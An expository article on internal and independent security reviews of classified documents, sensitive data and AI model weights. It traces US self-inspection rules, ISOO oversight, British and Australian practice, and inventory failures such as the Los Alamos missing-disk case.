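# Internal and independent security reviews of classified information, sensitive data and AI model weights

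## What a security review checks and who can run it

A security review checks whether an organisation is protecting the sensitive material it holds. Government departments run these reviews on classified documents, hospitals on patient records, and AI companies on model weights. The reviewer works from a list of the material, examines all or part of it, tests the locks and access rules around it, and reports problems to someone who can fix them. The reviewer may be an employee of the organisation or an outsider, such as someone sent by the legislature, and people who care about security disagree over which is better.

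A reviewer checking a memorandum marked Secret in a US government office starts with the markings on the page. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of and Compliance with Certain Classification Requirements* (2013) lists the markings it should carry. A banner at the top and bottom gives the highest classification level of anything inside, and each paragraph starts with its own level. A block of text gives the name of the person who classified the document, the source or guide that person relied on, and the date or event when its classification ends.

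A document can carry all of those markings and still be wrongly classified. The same auditors pulled a classified FBI document nominating someone for the terrorist watchlist and asked why it was classified when the watchlist is not. The official responsible had been following another intelligence agency's practice and agreed that the document should have been unclassified.

Defense Department reviewers inspect safes using a checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026). They first look for a label on the front showing approval by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. They also look at the form that records changes of combination. Staff must change the combination when the safe enters service, when they suspect that an outsider has learned it, and when anyone who knows it leaves, unless other safeguards keep that person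 away from the lock.

Finally, the reviewer checks who has had access to the safe. Staff write their initials and the time on GSA's *Security Container Check Sheet* (2020) whenever they open, close or check it. Someone must check the safe at least once on any day when people enter the area, even if no one opens it. The reviewer compares the initials with the list of people allowed access. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) limits access to people whom the agency has found eligible, who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and who need the information ("need to know").

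The sheet shows who opened the safe, but not who read the memorandum. Federal safeguarding rules (eCFR, *Subpart E—Safeguarding*) require records of who read a document only where locks, technology and vetting are not enough to deter and detect intruders. So even in a well-run office, the reviewer may have to infer who read it, which is what she most wants to know.

### What organisations hold

The approval label, the combination rule and the check sheet are all controls, specific safeguards that a reviewer can test. A finding is a fault that the reviewer records and the organisation must then correct. The memorandum is part of the office's holdings, which are the sensitive items it keeps and every copy of them. The team that keeps and uses the holdings is the holding unit. Holdings include copies because a photocopy of a Secret memorandum reveals as much as the original, and the federal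 rules put both under the same controls.

The 2009 order defines three levels of US classification by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. The level determines how much protection the unit holding the information must provide. A safe containing Top Secret papers needs an additional safeguard, such as an inspection every two hours by a cleared employee or an alarm that brings guards within 15 minutes. The same model of safe can hold Confidential papers without one.

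Controlled unclassified information is a much broader category outside these levels. It is not secret in the legal sense, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it, as with personal details or police files. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees how agencies handle both classified and controlled unclassified information. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), only about half of federal agencies had completed and implemented a policy for the latter.

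Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, but these measures do not protect the weights from theft, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The executive order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so it normally does not cover a private company's weights. RAND, a research institute, has proposed a separate scale of security levels for model weights.

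### Four questions

Reviews of all these holdings check some combination of whether everything is accounted for, whether it is correctly labelled, whether the controls are working, and whether only authorised people got access. People often use "secure" to cover all four, but an organisation can do well on one and fail another.

In October 2023, auditors from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General who were examining an FBI contract visited the building where the bureau destroys old computers and storage media. The visit worried them enough that they wrote to the FBI director before finishing the audit. Their letter is titled *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Inventory Management* (2024).

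Accounting was the weakest area. The FBI tracked each computer by a property label on its case, so a hard drive was no longer tracked once a technician removed it. Field offices did not always state how many drives they were sending, so the receiving team could not check that they had all arrived. When a computer arrived without a drive, staff did not ask why. Paper records can also go missing. An inventory at a National Archives records centre found 81 boxes of Top Secret or nuclear weapons information missing, as Aftergood reported in *Classified Records Said to be Missing from National Archives* (2012), and staff could not locate another 1,540 boxes of Secret or Confidential material. An official said there was no indication of theft or espionage, though nobody knew where the boxes were.

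Under FBI policy, staff were supposed to mark a drive with its classification when they removed it from a computer, but they had been marking only the computer's case. One open box marked "non-accountable" contained drives marked Secret, drives marked unclassified and drives with no marking. Labelling faults are usually more routine. ISOO's inspectors read 161 classified documents in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, most often a missing list of sources. That omission exposes nothing by itself, but it makes it hard for a later reader to work out why the document is classified.

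Several of the building's controls had lapsed. One camera did not work, and staff did not lower a metal door at the end of the day and could not explain why. The wrapping had torn on a container stored there since January 2022, exposing drives marked Secret. The building's interim approval to store classified material in the open had expired in March 2016, and the FBI granted final approval only in January 2024, after the auditors had asked to see it. The bureau called this an administrative oversight and said it had made the required improvements in the meantime, but could not show when.

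The building was open to 395 people, including 63 contractors from at least 17 companies, and no barrier kept those who worked on other things away from the drives. The supervisor and a contractor both confirmed that they would not notice a theft, because nobody counted the drives. The failure to keep a list did more harm here than any missing lock, because without a list no reviewer can establish whether anyone took a drive.

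Controls and access also need separate answers because testing a control shows whether it would stop an intruder now, while access concerns what has already happened. A control may be broken without anyone having got through, and even a perfect one does not stop a cleared employee from opening a file out of curiosity.

### Who does the reviewing

The custodian, who holds the material, reviews it most often. Initialling a check sheet at closing time is a very small review. The next reviewer is the unit's security officer. In the Justice Department, each branch has a Security Programs Manager who trains staff, deals with violations and supervises the annual self-inspection. A self-inspection is a review by the unit that holds the material or by its own organisation's security staff, and eCFR's *Subpart F—Self-Inspections* requires federal agencies to conduct them.

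Internal auditors are employees from outside the holding unit who report to the top of the organisation or its board. Internal audit is standard in banks and listed companies. According to Gomez and colleagues, a chief audit executive usually proposes a plan of work and the board approves it, and a company may hand some or all of the work to an outside firm. A sister unit, which is a body of similar rank under the same parent, can also run a review. For example, staff from another laboratory in the same ministry may visit for a week and go through the safes.

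Independent reviewers do not belong to the organisation or answer to its head. Some work for an outside inspectorate with standing authority to visit, such as ISOO, which made five on-site inspections in fiscal year 2024. Others are assessors hired under contract. AI developers already pay groups such as METR and Apollo Research for specialist tests of their models. They also pay for security certificates under the ISO and SOC 2 schemes, which they advertise to customers. State auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), work for the legislature. In 2006 the GAO examined how the Justice Department managed classified information, including whether it had acted on ISOO's recommendations.

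The table gives the usual arrangements, though there are exceptions to nearly every entry.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who appoints | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | The holding unit | The head of the unit | A supervisor, if anyone |
| Unit's security officer | The holding unit | The head of the unit | The head of the unit and the central security staff |
| Internal audit | The organisation | The board or chief executive | The board |
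| Sister unit | The shared parent body | The parent body, or the two units by agreement | Both units and the parent body |
| Outside inspectorate | The government, through a separate budget | The government or another agency | The inspected organisation and the government |
| Hired assessor | The organisation under review | The organisation under review | The organisation, then anyone it chooses to show |
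| State auditor | The legislature | The legislature or head of state, under a law | The legislature and usually the public |

### Independence by degrees

The three columns are tests of a reviewer's independence. Whoever pays can decline to pay next time, whoever appoints the reviewer can look for someone agreeable, and whoever reads the report first can withhold it or ask for softer wording. Few reviewers pass or fail all three tests, so it makes more sense to ask how independent a reviewer is, and of whom, than whether the reviewer is independent.

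A hired assessor can be less independent than she appears. She has never worked for the organisation, but she is about as dependent as the custodian for her pay and appointment. An internal auditor is on the organisation's payroll but may have a better reporting line, because the board will see a bad result even if the head of security doesn't want it to. If the assessor's contract is with the head of security, the board may hear only that the company has its certificate.

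ISOO does well on all three tests in relation to any single agency. The Archivist appoints its director with the president's approval, and it reports to the president at least once a year. It is less independent of the president, who is in charge of the agencies it inspects. Its access is also limited. An agency head who thinks that showing ISOO a category of information would pose an exceptional national security risk can recommend that the president deny access, and ISOO cannot see the information until the president decides.

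Inspectors general are harder to label as internal or independent. The Justice Department's inspector general is part of the department he audits, but the president appoints him, the Senate confirms him, and Congress ordered the 2013 audit by law. His office was fairly independent when it reviewed the FBI's documents. But it also produces classified documents and made 185 classification decisions in the year under examination, so the auditors excluded its own documents to avoid a conflict of interest.

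Some schemes combine internal and independent review. In a verified self-assessment, the unit that holds the material rates itself, and an independent reviewer then checks the rating against evidence.

Those who prefer insiders as reviewers argue that they know the material. Insiders can tell that a paragraph is secret because of what it implies, or that a file is in the wrong place because they remember where it used to be, and they can check every day, while an inspector may come once in several years. They are also already cleared, whereas every outsider given proper access is one more person who could leak. Gomez and colleagues consider this a real drawback for AI companies, because the technical access that makes an audit worthwhile also adds to the security risk. Those who prefer outsiders reply that knowledge is of little use to a reviewer with a reason to overlook faults. An insider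 may have caused the fault or work with the person who did, and will have to live with the result. An outsider has less reason to excuse faults, and may notice habits that everyone in the unit stopped noticing years ago. Much of the disagreement is about whether reviews more often fail because reviewers don't recognise faults or because they recognise them and let them go.

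## How self-inspection became the rule and outside inspection was added

US agencies have inspected their own handling of secrets since at least the early 1950s. Presidents have added outside inspectors, mostly by executive order, which binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress. Each main order replaced the one before it, so reading them in sequence gives a fair picture of how much each president trusted agencies to check themselves.

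President Truman issued an executive order on classification in September 1951, and the White House (1951) announced a continuing review of classification in all agencies. The review had two aims: to keep secrets safe, and to stop officials from using classification to withhold harmless information. Later presidents kept both aims, although the same reviewer isn't well suited to both. The office that holds a document has good reason to protect it, but much less reason to ask whether it should have been classified, especially if the answer would embarrass someone there.

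### Inspection inside the departments

President Eisenhower replaced Truman's order in November 1953 with *Executive Order 10501*. It required each department head to appoint "experienced persons" to supervise the handling of classified material, with authority to set up "adequate and active inspection programs". The head also had to name staff to continually review the department's compliance, with both of Truman's aims in mind. Designated control officers kept registers of Top Secret documents.

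Departments therefore already had a duty to inspect themselves in 1953, but the order did not set how often they had to do it or how many documents they had to examine. They did not have to send their results to anyone outside, and each could decide what "adequate and active" meant.

The outside check was weaker still. The National Security Council, the president's committee of senior officials for foreign and defence policy, had to continually review how the order was carried out, but the order gave it no inspectors and no express right to enter a department or open its files. The council's members included the secretaries of state and defence, whose departments held a large share of the secrets. Outsiders with a complaint could write to a member of the president's staff.

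In 1972, President Nixon's *Executive Order 11652* created the Interagency Classification Review Committee to help the council. Its members came from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the council's staff, and the president chose its chairman. The committee approved each department's regulations and handled complaints from inside and outside government. Departments had to hand over any document the chairman requested.

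The Information Security Oversight Office traces the idea of an independent overseer to this committee. Judged by who paid its members, who appointed them and whom they reported to, though, the committee was closer to a group of sister units, since most of its members came from the departments it oversaw. *Executive Order 11714* (1973) added the Archivist of the United States, whose agency mostly keeps old records rather than creating new classified information.

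Nixon's order dropped the internal inspection programmes that Eisenhower had required. A department head had to appoint a senior member of staff to ensure "effective compliance", set up a committee to deal with complaints, and train employees. Each department decided how the senior official would check compliance.

### An inspector with a right to visit

President Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) replaced the committee with a permanent office, ISOO, led by a full-time director. The Administrator of General Services appointed the director with the president's approval. In the accompanying statement, the White House explained that "experience has taught us that strong oversight is needed".

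ISOO's director could conduct on-site reviews at any agency that handled classified information and could require an agency to declassify a document it had classified in breach of the order, though the agency could appeal to the National Security Council. The committee had no stated power to do either.

Agency heads could refuse access on the same ground of exceptional risk as today, but on their own authority rather than the president's. The director could appeal a refusal to the council. If the council failed to decide, the refusal expired after a year.

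The order was less exact about what agencies had to do themselves. Each agency had to name a senior official to run "an active oversight program", but could decide what that programme involved.

President Reagan's Executive Order 12356 of April 1982 kept ISOO but weakened its position. The order dropped the one-year limit on refusals of ISOO inspections, so a refusal now stood until the council ruled on it. It also let the senior official in charge of an agency's information security, as well as the agency head, refuse an inspection, even though that official ran the programme being inspected. But the White House (1982) promised that ISOO would continue its government-wide monitoring.

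The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) had only 13 staff and a budget of $918,000 to oversee about 70 agencies and offices, according to its *1988 Report to the President* (1989). Those agencies reported conducting 23,759 self-inspections in the 1988 fiscal year. Anyone who saw only the yearly statistical form that agencies sent to ISOO might have thought the system was healthy.

But ISOO had found that most self-inspections did not include reading any classified documents, so inspectors could miss papers that were wrongly marked. In 1986 ISOO therefore began its own special document reviews. During fiscal year 1988, three pairs of its analysts read 8,511 documents from 22 agencies and judged that 103 clearly should not have been classified. They had doubts about another 157 and thought that 153 more contained some paragraphs that should have been unclassified.

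In the same year the agencies, which made about 10.4 million classification decisions, reported 176 cases of overclassification from their own checks. ISOO's six reviewers found more than half as many clear cases by reading only a few thousand documents. The comparison is rough because ISOO warned that its documents came mostly from headquarters and were not fully representative, and because whether a fact needs to be secret is partly a matter of opinion. But these caveats are too small to explain the difference between the rates at which ISOO and the agencies found overclassification.

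Many of the insiders in 1988 had never looked at the documents, which complicates the argument over whether insiders fail to recognise faults or let them go. ISOO's remedy was more and better self-inspection, with regular sampling of what agencies classified. It had only 13 people, so it could hardly have proposed to do the work itself.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) was still visiting agencies and reading their documents in 1994, according to its *1994 annual report*. It moved from the General Services Administration to the White House budget office for the next fiscal year, and later to the National Archives.

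In 1995, President Clinton adopted ISOO's remedy in *Executive Order 12958*, which required each agency's senior official to maintain a self-inspection programme that included periodic review of the documents the agency classified.

Many agencies did little or nothing to meet their explicit duty to inspect themselves, although they knew that an inspectorate existed. According to the *2015 Report to the President* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a third of the agencies it visited in the decade before President Obama's 2009 order, when President Clinton's order was in force, had no self-inspection programme. Another third had a very weak one. ISOO did not visit every agency, so the proportions across the whole government may have been different.

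Obama's order made it harder for agencies to hide neglect of self-inspection. They now have to review representative samples of their classification decisions, authorise officials to correct any mistakes, and report to ISOO's director every year on the programme and its findings. By 2015 agencies were reporting that they had self-inspection programmes. ISOO confirmed on its visits that some were very strong and others still needed work.

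### The rule in force

Section 2001.60 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Self-Inspections*, sets out the detailed requirements. The senior agency official, who also runs the agency's classification programme, directs the self-inspections, chooses the methods and appoints agency staff to help. Their stated purpose is to give the official the information needed to judge how well the programme is working, so the person who runs the programme is also the main reader of the results.

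Agencies must conduct self-inspections at least once a year. The senior official can order them more often, depending on what the programme needs and how much the agency classifies. Agencies with special access programmes, which further restrict who may see especially sensitive information, must also evaluate those programmes every year.

The main part of a self-inspection is a regular review of "representative samples" of original and derivative classification actions. An original classification is the first decision to classify information. A derivative classification applies an existing decision to a new document, as when an analyst summarises a Secret report in a memorandum. Agencies reported 53,425 original decisions in fiscal year 2015 and about 52.8 million derivative ones, nearly a thousand times as many. Most of a representative sample will therefore be derivative, and the reviewer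 will mostly check whether writers copied someone else's decision correctly.

The sample must cover every part of the agency that generates classified information and include different kinds of material, such as email. It must be "proportionally sufficient to enable a credible assessment". The rule gives no number or formula, so the senior official decides what is credible. In 1988, ISOO doubted that anyone could construct a fully representative sample of classified documents, partly because the amount and type of classified material change with world events.

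Some agencies have trouble producing documents for inspection. When ISOO visits an agency, it usually asks to see 200 documents from the previous two years. In 2015, three of the nine agencies it visited could not produce half of what it requested, although they had reported between 35 and 170 times that many classification decisions. ISOO could not tell whether the reported numbers were wrong or the security staff could not retrieve the documents. If the staff could not retrieve them for ISOO, they presumably could not do so for their own inspections either.

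Document reviewers must be "knowledgeable" about the classification and marking rules and must have access to the relevant classification guides, which specify what information an agency classifies and at what level. One of the nine agencies did not include classified documents in its self-inspections, and two others looked at documents without thoroughly checking how staff had classified and marked them. ISOO reminded agencies that reviewers need enough expertise.

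The rule does not require reviewers to be independent of the unit they review. The senior official may send someone from another office or ask a unit's own security officer to check its documents, and the text does not forbid reviewers from checking memoranda they wrote themselves. The drafters tried to ensure that reviewers could recognise a mistake, but did not address their possible reluctance to find one.

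The rule is also stricter about classification decisions than about safeguarding. It requires agencies to sample classification decisions, but says only that self-inspections "should" cover the other parts of the programme, including safeguarding and security violations, and "should" include interviews with people who produce and use classified information. The yearly report must summarise findings in all these areas, so an agency cannot leave them out entirely. But the section sets no minimum number of safes to open or access records to read. It also does not require anyone to count the holdings, so an agency could comply fully with the sampling clause and still lose classified material.

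The last clauses require an agency to record its findings internally, in whatever format the senior official prefers. Its annual report to ISOO must describe the programme and its findings, and give the volume of material reviewed, the number and type of discrepancies, the corrections made or planned, and any good practices found during inspections.

Agencies do admit to failures in these reports, at least when answering a direct question on a form. In 2015 only half of them reported at least 90% compliance with the rule that managers reviewing staff performance must assess how staff handle classified information. But nearly 24% of agencies reported deficiencies without listing any corrective action, and another 19.6% listed corrections for only some of the deficiencies they reported.

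Obama's 2009 order and the rule under it were still in force in August 2026. The 6 August version of the Code of Federal Regulations includes the rule, section 2001.60, and a June 2026 White House memorandum on classified networks cancelled two older directives but not the order. Critics of the system want changes beyond who does the reviewing. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, called overclassification one of the "least addressed" failures of modern government.

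### Companies that hold government secrets

The government also shares classified information with private companies, such as weapons manufacturers, and gives them less latitude than it gives its own agencies. Part 117 of title 32, the federal rule for these companies, requires each of them to inspect itself at least once a year. A senior manager must then certify to the government in writing that the company has done so. Government officials also carry out their own security reviews of the companies.

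Executive Order 12829 of 1993 put the Secretary of Defense in charge of inspecting and monitoring the contractors. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence may oversee their own. Other agencies have to sign an agreement with the Secretary of Defense, who then arranges the inspections for them. The CIA has a separate arrangement through the Director of National Intelligence.

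A contractor is in a weaker position than an agency during an inspection because the inspector represents a customer. A company that does badly may lose its access to classified information, and with it the contract, while an agency that does badly gets a critical report from ISOO.

The arrangement depends on agencies completing their paperwork. In 2015 ISOO asked them for the first time whether they met the basic requirements for contractors. About 57% said they had contracts involving classified information, but ISOO knew of several others that had not reported theirs. Of the agencies that reported such contracts and needed an agreement with the Defense Department, 85.7% said they had one. ISOO began following up with the rest to learn whether they were breaking the rules or had misunderstood the question.

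### After the WikiLeaks disclosures

In 2010 the website WikiLeaks published large collections of US military and diplomatic documents that an army intelligence analyst had copied from a classified network. The sampling that Obama had ordered a few months earlier was of little use against a leak like this, because even if every document had been marked correctly, one person with a clearance could still have copied that many without anyone noticing.

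The government began with self-inspection in January 2011, when the White House budget office told agencies to assess how well they were protecting classified information on their computer systems. That October, Obama issued Executive Order 13587, which left primary responsibility with the agencies that use classified networks, as Defense Daily reported. Each had to name a senior official for sharing and protecting classified information and set up a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak it.

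The order combined internal and outside review more deliberately than earlier orders had. Each agency must assess its own compliance and report the results to a steering committee every year. It must also give access to a task force on insider threats and to the officials responsible for protecting classified networks, so they can make independent assessments as a check on the agency's own.

Those assessments may not be fully independent. Staff from the budget office and the National Security Council chair the steering committee, and FEDweek listed the State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the CIA among its members. ISOO also has a seat. The Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) are responsible for the networks, and their own organisations run some of the largest ones. The arrangement resembles Nixon's 1972 committee, in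 which departments that held secrets oversaw each other's secrecy.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum kept outside review among the agencies that hold sensitive information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, the memorandum makes the director of the NSA responsible for evaluating the security of national security systems, the government's name for classified and other sensitive defence and intelligence networks. A re-established interagency committee sets the minimum requirements. The NSA has expertise that an office of ISOO's size could not easily match, but it is also one of the agencies with the most to protect, and it needs to stay on good terms with the others.

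### Britain and Australia

Other governments have also had to choose between self-inspection and outside inspection. Japan copied the American approach, setting up an office similar to ISOO after a cabinet minister, Masako Mori, visited ISOO. Britain and Australia relied on self-assessment for longer. Their debates are about cyber security across government, where much of the data is sensitive but not classified, so they are not an exact parallel to the US orders, but they involve the same problem of trusting people to rate their own work.

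Australian departments report to the government on their own compliance with the Protective Security Policy Framework, the national rules for protecting people, information and property. Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit concluded that "persistent optimism bias" in the cyber security part of these reports was giving ministers an unclear picture. It urged the government to consider external checks on the reports, according to Brandon How's article *Govt urged to end reliance on ‘inadequate’ cyber self-assessments*. If checking every agency was too much, it suggested starting with those where the risk was greatest.

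The committee proposed verified self-assessment rather than an end to self-reporting. Bias is a milder charge than dishonesty, because a security manager who has spent the year fixing things may sincerely believe that the department is in better shape than it is. Checking her assessment against evidence can correct that belief, but threatening to punish her for lying would not.

Britain went further in April 2023, when it stopped relying on departments' own assessments and launched GovAssure, under which outsiders check how well departments protect their critical systems. The first results were poor. In March 2025 Vincent Devine, the head of the government's security function, appeared before the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee to explain why the government had taken so long to introduce outside checks.

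"We were probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment," Devine said, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government under-prepared for catastrophic cyber attack, hears PAC*. The government had recognised the cyber threat in 2010 and started spending serious money on it in 2016, but it did not introduce the scheme until seven years after that. Devine said officials had not been alert enough to the danger, probably because Britain had not yet suffered the attacks that later made it clear to them.

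His answer deserves some weight because he was criticising the record of the government whose security he oversees, though it also makes the new scheme look good. He faulted officials at the centre, who accepted the ratings for years because nothing had gone wrong badly enough to make them ask for proof. He did not claim that departments had deliberately misled anyone.

Outside checks could not solve the problem quickly. Bella Powell, the cyber director in Devine's group, told the MPs that "we are driving the car and building it at the same time". Reviewers need the same skills as the people who protect the systems, and those skills were scarce. One in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or had a temporary occupant in 2023–24, and 70% of specialist security architects were on temporary contracts. Experts cannot repair their own department's systems while they are checking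 another's. Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told the committee that the government had to decide how much assurance it wanted and set priorities according to risk.

The MPs were more worried that the government did not know how many old, vulnerable computer systems its departments and their associated bodies had. Neither kind of reviewer could supply that information. Joanna Davinson, the interim chief digital officer, said officials had asked departments for it and were extending the exercise to other organisations, but that this took resources. Clive Betts, a Labour MP, pointed out that the government could hardly judge the threat to these systems if it did not know what they were.

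## Listing what is held before anyone reviews it

Betts's complaint applies to paper and disks as much as to old computers. A reviewer cannot select or examine something that the list of holdings leaves out. The list may also include an item that never existed, in which case she will search for it, fail to find it and report a loss. Such an error helped to shut down an American nuclear weapons laboratory in 2004.

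### Registering each copy

Making a reliable list is mostly clerical work. Air Mobility Command's *Top Secret Control* (2018) sets out the steps for the part of the US Air Force that flies transport and refuelling aircraft. The commander of a unit that regularly handles Top Secret material appoints a control officer, with at least one deputy, to look after it. When a document arrives, the control officer checks that no pages are missing and returns a signed receipt to the sender. She gives the document the next number in the unit's register, writes that number on the front and files a page about it in a binder, which she keeps apart from the documents.

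The register records each document's subject and date of arrival, and the number and location of each copy. Copies need separate numbers because an office that lists only titles could lose one of two copies and still find the title on the shelf. The document's cover sheet names everyone who has had access to it. The control officer enters each name only once, so the sheet shows who could have read the document but not how often.

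Every later movement of a document needs a record too. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy requires a continuous chain of receipts for its Top Secret documents, so that someone has signed for each one at every stage. Destruction needs more care, because a custodian who has lost a document could claim to have shredded it. At Air Mobility Command, two people with Top Secret access must confirm that they may destroy a document, destroy it together and sign the record, which the unit keeps for five years. The Treasury Department also requires a cleared witness, and forbids staff to leave Top Secret papers in a burn bag for someone to destroy later.

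### Counting in both directions

Air Mobility Command's units count all their Top Secret material every January, and again when a new control officer takes over. The person counting finds the document for each open entry in the register, and must see any that are out on loan. She also takes every document out of the safe and looks for its entry in the register. She then goes through the entries closed since the last count and checks that a receipt or a destruction record explains each one. The count includes any NATO documents in the account, which staff identify as NATO on their forms.

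Comparing totals would be much quicker, but it can miss faults. If the register lists 50 documents and the safe contains 50, one listed document may still be missing while the safe holds an unlisted one. Looking for each listed document in the safe reveals the missing one, but finding the unlisted one means also checking each document in the safe against the register. An office that only works from the register could keep an unlisted document for years, and nobody would notice if it then disappeared.

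The control officer and her deputies may not take part in the count. The commander must personally choose someone else who has a Top Secret clearance and understands the procedures. An incoming control officer may do the count, which makes sense because she will be responsible for anything missing once she accepts the account.

The U.S. Army used a different safeguard in the edition of its rules that it replaced in 2000. Under *AR 380-5 Chapter VII Access, Dissemination, and Accountability*, the control officer personally counted a tenth of the documents each month, covering them all by the tenth month. A cleared official with "neither personal nor supervisory responsibility" for the documents witnessed each monthly report. Excluding supervisors was sensible, since a loss would embarrass them too.

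The Air Force method is the safer of the two. The Army's control officer knew where everything was and so could count faster, but the rule had the official witness the report, and a busy official might have signed it without looking in the safe. The Army has since dropped some related safeguards. In 2000 it ended a programme that had generally barred people from working alone with Top Secret material. The U.S. Army's *Army Information Security Program* (2019) cancelled the standard forms for registering documents and recording who had seen them, although the duties behind those forms may remain.

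Civilian offices don't always involve a second person in the count. Under *Top secret control*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, a senior administrator tells each of the agency's offices to count its Top Secret material by 1 May. Each office head then tells the security officer that the count is satisfactorily complete. The security officer or the FBI investigates any discrepancy that suggests a loss, but they rely on the office to find it.

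Full counts are practical only for small collections. The old Army rules let senior officials exempt large repositories from a full count if staff counted every document used in the past year and a tenth of the rest. The Army required records of receipt and dispatch for Secret material but no yearly count, and it prohibited units from adding their own administrative controls for Confidential papers. A separate U.S. Army regulation, *Safeguarding and Controlling Communications Security Material*, covers cryptographic keys, which can unlock many messages at once.

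Offices can also make counting easier by keeping less. The Defense Department expects its offices to hold a yearly review and clean-out day because surplus material is harder to account for, according to STIG Viewer's *Classified Annual Review* (2025). At Air Mobility Command, the commander must certify after each count that the unit still needs all its Top Secret documents.

### The disks that never existed

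On 7 July 2004, staff counting classified disks at Los Alamos National Laboratory could not find two of them. The laboratory began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). A week later a laser accident partially blinded a student. On 16 July the laboratory's director suspended all but critical work, and some activities did not fully resume until the following May.

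The department, which owns the laboratory, then ordered all its other sites to stop using their most sensitive removable disks and drives until they had counted them. Its independent oversight office was to verify that the new procedures were adequate. Almost all the sites were working normally again within six weeks. The count also turned up a discrepancy involving three electronic copies of a classified document in Albuquerque, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2004), which runs the weapons laboratories for the department.

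The disks that Los Alamos could not find had never existed. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains that the inventory contained numbers for two disks that staff never created. The employees responsible later falsified the inventory records to cover up the mistake. CBS News reported that a separate FBI investigation supported the finding that the disks had never existed.

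The government still penalized the University of California, which managed the laboratory. It paid the university $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee for the year, the largest such reduction for any national laboratory, according to the NNSA (2005). NNSA administrator Linton Brooks said the case had revealed major weaknesses in controlling classified material, and that the safety problems worried him even more. The penalty was reasonable on security grounds alone, because a laboratory that needed several investigations to establish that two disks had never existed would have struggled just as much to establish that two real ones were safe.

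The false entries were expensive, but their exact cost cannot be determined. The laboratory put the cost of the whole shutdown at $121 million, while the NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate, and both include the safety work. The other sites reported spending $13.2 million on their responses, mostly on counting disks, destroying unused ones and training staff.

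A two-way count could not have settled the matter by itself. It would have shown an entry without a disk, but the disk could have been stolen, destroyed without a record, or never made because a clerk assigned its number too early. Investigators needed other evidence, such as proof that someone had made the disk. In a different version of the problem that March, laboratory staff had discovered that someone had destroyed a classified disk without the proper paperwork, and they reported it correctly.

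The laboratory responded by keeping fewer disks and removing them from their users' custody. Before a count in late 2003, it held more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media, which it cut to about 35,000 by moving information onto secure networks. During the shutdown it reduced the number to 20,000 and put them in 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. From February 2005, the NNSA allowed weekly counts instead of daily ones. The new system also made it harder for a scientist to hide a mistake by altering the inventory.

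### Totals without documents behind them

Many agencies could not do a count like the one at Los Alamos because they only estimate how much they classify. In 2015, three agencies could not find even 100 documents for the Information Security Oversight Office, though each had reported between 7,000 and 34,000 classification decisions over the same two years.

ISOO saw a problem even if those figures were wrong and every document was within reach, because the security staff evidently did not know where in the agency people were classifying information. Either way, a self-inspection would cover whichever documents were easiest to find.

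The number of classified documents an agency reports can mislead even when no document is missing. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) inspected an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found that most were email replies or forwards. A forwarded email is still a copy that the agency must protect, so it belongs on a list of holdings, but an inspector can learn very little from it about how well people make classification decisions. Counting replies also distorts how many documents ISOO tries to read, because it aims to read about 1% of the derivatively classified documents that an agency reports. This was one agency, and ISOO did not estimate how common the problem was.

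These totals also leave out much of what agencies hold. They cover what an agency classifies in a year, but four of the five agencies that ISOO inspected in 2024 mainly used information that other agencies had classified. Such an agency could report a small, accurate total while holding a large amount of information classified elsewhere. Some material has also left the government, so agencies cannot find it by inspecting their own safes. In 2024, three organisations and one individual told ISOO that they had found potentially classified records in their possession, and ISOO took custody of them.

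### Who should write the list

The unit that holds the material has to write the first version of the list. Its staff know, for example, that a folder with a dull title contains a war plan, or that a colleague made an extra copy for a meeting. An outsider would need months to learn as much, and would have to ask the same people.

But a unit that writes its own list also decides what belongs on it, and may leave things out without meaning to hide them, as the FBI did with its loose hard drives. Sometimes the rules allow such gaps. The old Army regulation required units to account for working papers (notes and drafts) that contained Top Secret information. Units that routinely handled large volumes of them could apply for a waiver, although they still had to account for papers that they sent elsewhere, filed permanently or kept for more than 90 days. The waiver was practical, but it meant that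 the units with the most drafts to lose could be excused from accounting for many of them.

The best remedy is to compare the unit's list with records the unit does not control. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Top Secret Documents* provides for such a record. A central office in the Interior Department, the service's parent department, assigns a control number to each Top Secret document. The office storing the document may not change that number or add its own, and only the department's control officer can transfer the document to another office. If an office omits a document from its list, the central office should still have the number.

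A central register will miss a document that someone writes or copies locally without reporting it. A reviewer can look for such documents in copier logs, purchase orders for disks, network records and the receipts that other offices hold, and for unlisted copies of model weights in storage logs. In 2015, ISOO similarly used its own knowledge to identify agencies that had not reported their classified contracts. None of these sources is complete, but an employee who wanted to hide a missing item would have to alter all of them.

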